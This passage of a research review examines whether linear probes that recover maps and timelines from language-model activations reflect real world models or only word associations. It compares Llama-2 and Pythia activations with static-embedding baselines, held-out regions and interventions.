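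They also found that errors are more uneven in larger models. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality and which is 0 when every country has the same error. It rose with model size, both across countries and across continents, even though errors fell on every continent. If one country's error falls from 10 to 2 and another's from 20 to 8, the gap narrows from 10 to 6, but the Gini coefficient rises from 0.17 to 0.30 because the first country's error fell by a larger proportion. Scale seems to reduce error by the largest proportion where the model was already accurate.

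Barenholtz's results also suggest that accuracy depends on popularity. Some of Gurnee and Tegmark's entities have a vector in Wikipedia2Vec, a set of static embeddings for Wikipedia articles. For Llama-2-7B, R² was about 0.90 for places with a vector and 0.70 for places without one. For historical figures, it was about 0.82 with a vector and 0.68 without. Entities without a vector are probably less popular on average, although some may lack one only because their names didn't match. The historical figures without vectors also cover a narrower range of dates, which by itself lowers R².

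### Maps from word associations

Researchers were recovering maps from text before large language models existed. Godey and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which Louwerse and Benesh used word co-occurrences in *The Lord of the Rings* to predict the coordinates of places in Middle-earth.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, compared static Word2Vec embeddings with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They trained probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people, and measured how much lower each probe's error was than that of a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. With linear probes, the error was 50% lower for Word2Vec and 36% to 56% lower for the language models. With small neural networks as probes, Word2Vec did best, with an error 67% lower, compared with 58% for the best language model. The average errors were still about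 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, so the probes could identify little more than a city's continent.

Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the weak results to the small size of the models, the largest of which had about 345 million parameters, roughly 1/200 as many as Llama-2-70B. Size is a reasonable explanation for why Llama-2 does better, but they didn't test static embeddings on their dataset, which is much larger.

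Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how word associations can produce a map. Let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the frequencies of two place names, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which they appear near each other. They assume that

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ Pⱼ C(distance between i and j),

where C is larger for places that are close together. Embedding methods such as Word2Vec learn vectors that approximately reproduce log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ). Under this assumption, that is just log C, so the individual frequencies cancel out. A map can therefore come from counting words without having anything to do with how popular each place is.

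Karkada and colleagues prove that vectors learned from such data vary in waves across the map or timeline. The longest waves give a rough position, shorter ones add detail, and a linear probe can combine them to predict a coordinate or a year. They found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. Months form a circle in the vectors, and the circle remained even after the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned two months. Many other words vary with the seasons, so a model can still learn the months' order from them.

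### Static embeddings on the same entities

Barenholtz tested this explanation on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures, using the same kind of probe and train-test split. The simplest version of the test replaced a model's activations with the average of the static embeddings of the words in each name. Depending on the embeddings used, R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. These scores are well below Llama-2's and slightly below the roughly 0.60 that Garg's spelling baseline reached on each dataset.

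The static vectors seem to reflect regional writing habits. Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors were most similar to those of places further east or west. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western ones to names of American universities and cities, such as "purdue" and "anaheim". Some individual words correlated with a coordinate at up to 0.45.

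An average of word vectors can't distinguish two towns with the same name, or recognise that a combination of common words refers to a particular person. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec's entity vectors. Each belongs to a single Wikipedia article and reflects the words around links to that article, along with the other articles it shares links with. The table covers the 89% of places and 63% of figures that have an entity vector:

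| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
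| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The entity vectors and Llama-2 have statistically indistinguishable R² for year of death, but Llama-2 has a clearly higher R² for coordinates, where it explains about half of the variance that the entity vectors miss.

R² also understates the language models' advantage on places. Pythia and the entity vectors have nearly the same R², but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong continent can cancel out much better accuracy on the rest.

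The comparison also favours the entity vectors because the researcher specifies the entity, while a language model has to identify it from the name, and because the vectors come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. Barenholtz presents the vectors' results as proof that fixed associations can support this much decoding, not as a fair comparison with a transformer.

### Countries, centuries and finer positions

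The probes mostly predict which country a place is in or which century a person died in. Differences between countries account for 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude, and differences between centuries account for 99.6% of the variance in year of death. Barenholtz therefore subtracted the group averages and correlated what remained, to test how well each probe ordered entities within a country or century. Llama-2's correlations within countries were 0.36 for latitude and 0.24 for longitude, compared with 0.25 and 0.11 for the entity vectors. Within centuries, no correlation was above 0.14.

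Barenholtz argues that word associations would produce this pattern. People in the same country share a language, institutions and a currency, but these reveal little about whether a town is in the north or the south. A real map or timeline should also be accurate within countries and centuries.

This argument is more convincing for places than for dates. The historical figures died over nearly 3,000 years, so dividing them into centuries leaves almost no variance within each group. A probe must therefore improve its R² mainly by getting closer to the right century, even if the model represents dates very accurately. Llama-2's median error of 84 years is still too large to order people within a century.

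The weak ordering of places within countries is partly due to the probe. An ordinary probe learns mostly from the large differences between countries. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that could linearly predict the country and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing the remaining information shared with GloVe lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore encodes more about positions within countries than an ordinary probe recovers, and GloVe's word associations account for only a small part of that information.

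### Held-out regions and interventions

Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that a model might represent only which country each place is in. A probe could then produce a good map by assigning each country its average coordinates, even though the model itself contained no map. To test this, they trained probes with one country held out at a time. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was, so random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, holding out the country raised this error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put held-out countries in the right direction relative to others but in the wrong absolute position. They call this weak evidence that the model represents space, since the model could also have features for larger regions.

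When Barenholtz held out whole continents, R² was negative for every representation, including −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude with Llama-2-7B. If the activations contained a single linear map of the world, a probe trained on four continents should have located places on the fifth. The activations might still contain accurate regional maps that don't line up, which would be closer to the hierarchical structure that Gurnee and Tegmark suspect.

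The results for time are better. Holding out a single century raised Gurnee and Tegmark's error for Llama-2-70B only from 0.115 to 0.119. But static embeddings can also predict dates in a held-out period. When Barenholtz held out periods of about two centuries with training data on both sides, GloVe's median error was 156 to 183 years, about the same as its usual 174. Llama-2's was 97 to 133 years. Over all five held-out periods, including the earliest and latest, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia but negative for every static embedding tested. This is modest evidence that the language models contain some information about time that the static embeddings lack.

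Interventions test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons whose weights resembled the probe's directions, including one in Llama-2-7B that correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of creative works. When they fixed this neuron at different values, the model's predicted decade changed for a song, a film and a book. The neuron evidently affects the model's answers about dates, but it could do so by tracking vocabulary typical of an era. *More than Correlation* (2023) describes an experiment that edits a city's activations towards another city's coordinates and checks which country a separate classifier then predicts. The result can't show whether the activations encode a map or only country membership, because the predicted country would change in either case.

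Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack a map or a timeline, and none of the static-embedding comparisons addresses causal evidence. The largest model tested was Llama-2-7B, so larger models might generalise better to new regions. The word-average baseline ignores word order and probably understates what word associations can support.

### Why a frequency control is not enough

Probes for place and time still need a frequency control, because the choice of entities can link fame to date without anyone intending it.

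A coordinate probe would easily pass a frequency control but could still get most of its score from word associations. The baseline should therefore also include static embeddings, preferably entity vectors. Log frequency should be a separate input because the vectors encode it imperfectly.

Barenholtz suggests testing entities whose location or date differs from what the surrounding words imply. Réunion, for example, is a French department in the Indian Ocean, and much of what people write about it involves French institutions. A probe that relies on those associations should place it too close to France. If a language model's probe located many such places correctly while a probe on entity vectors placed them too close to the wrong country, word association would be a much less plausible explanation for the first probe's accuracy.
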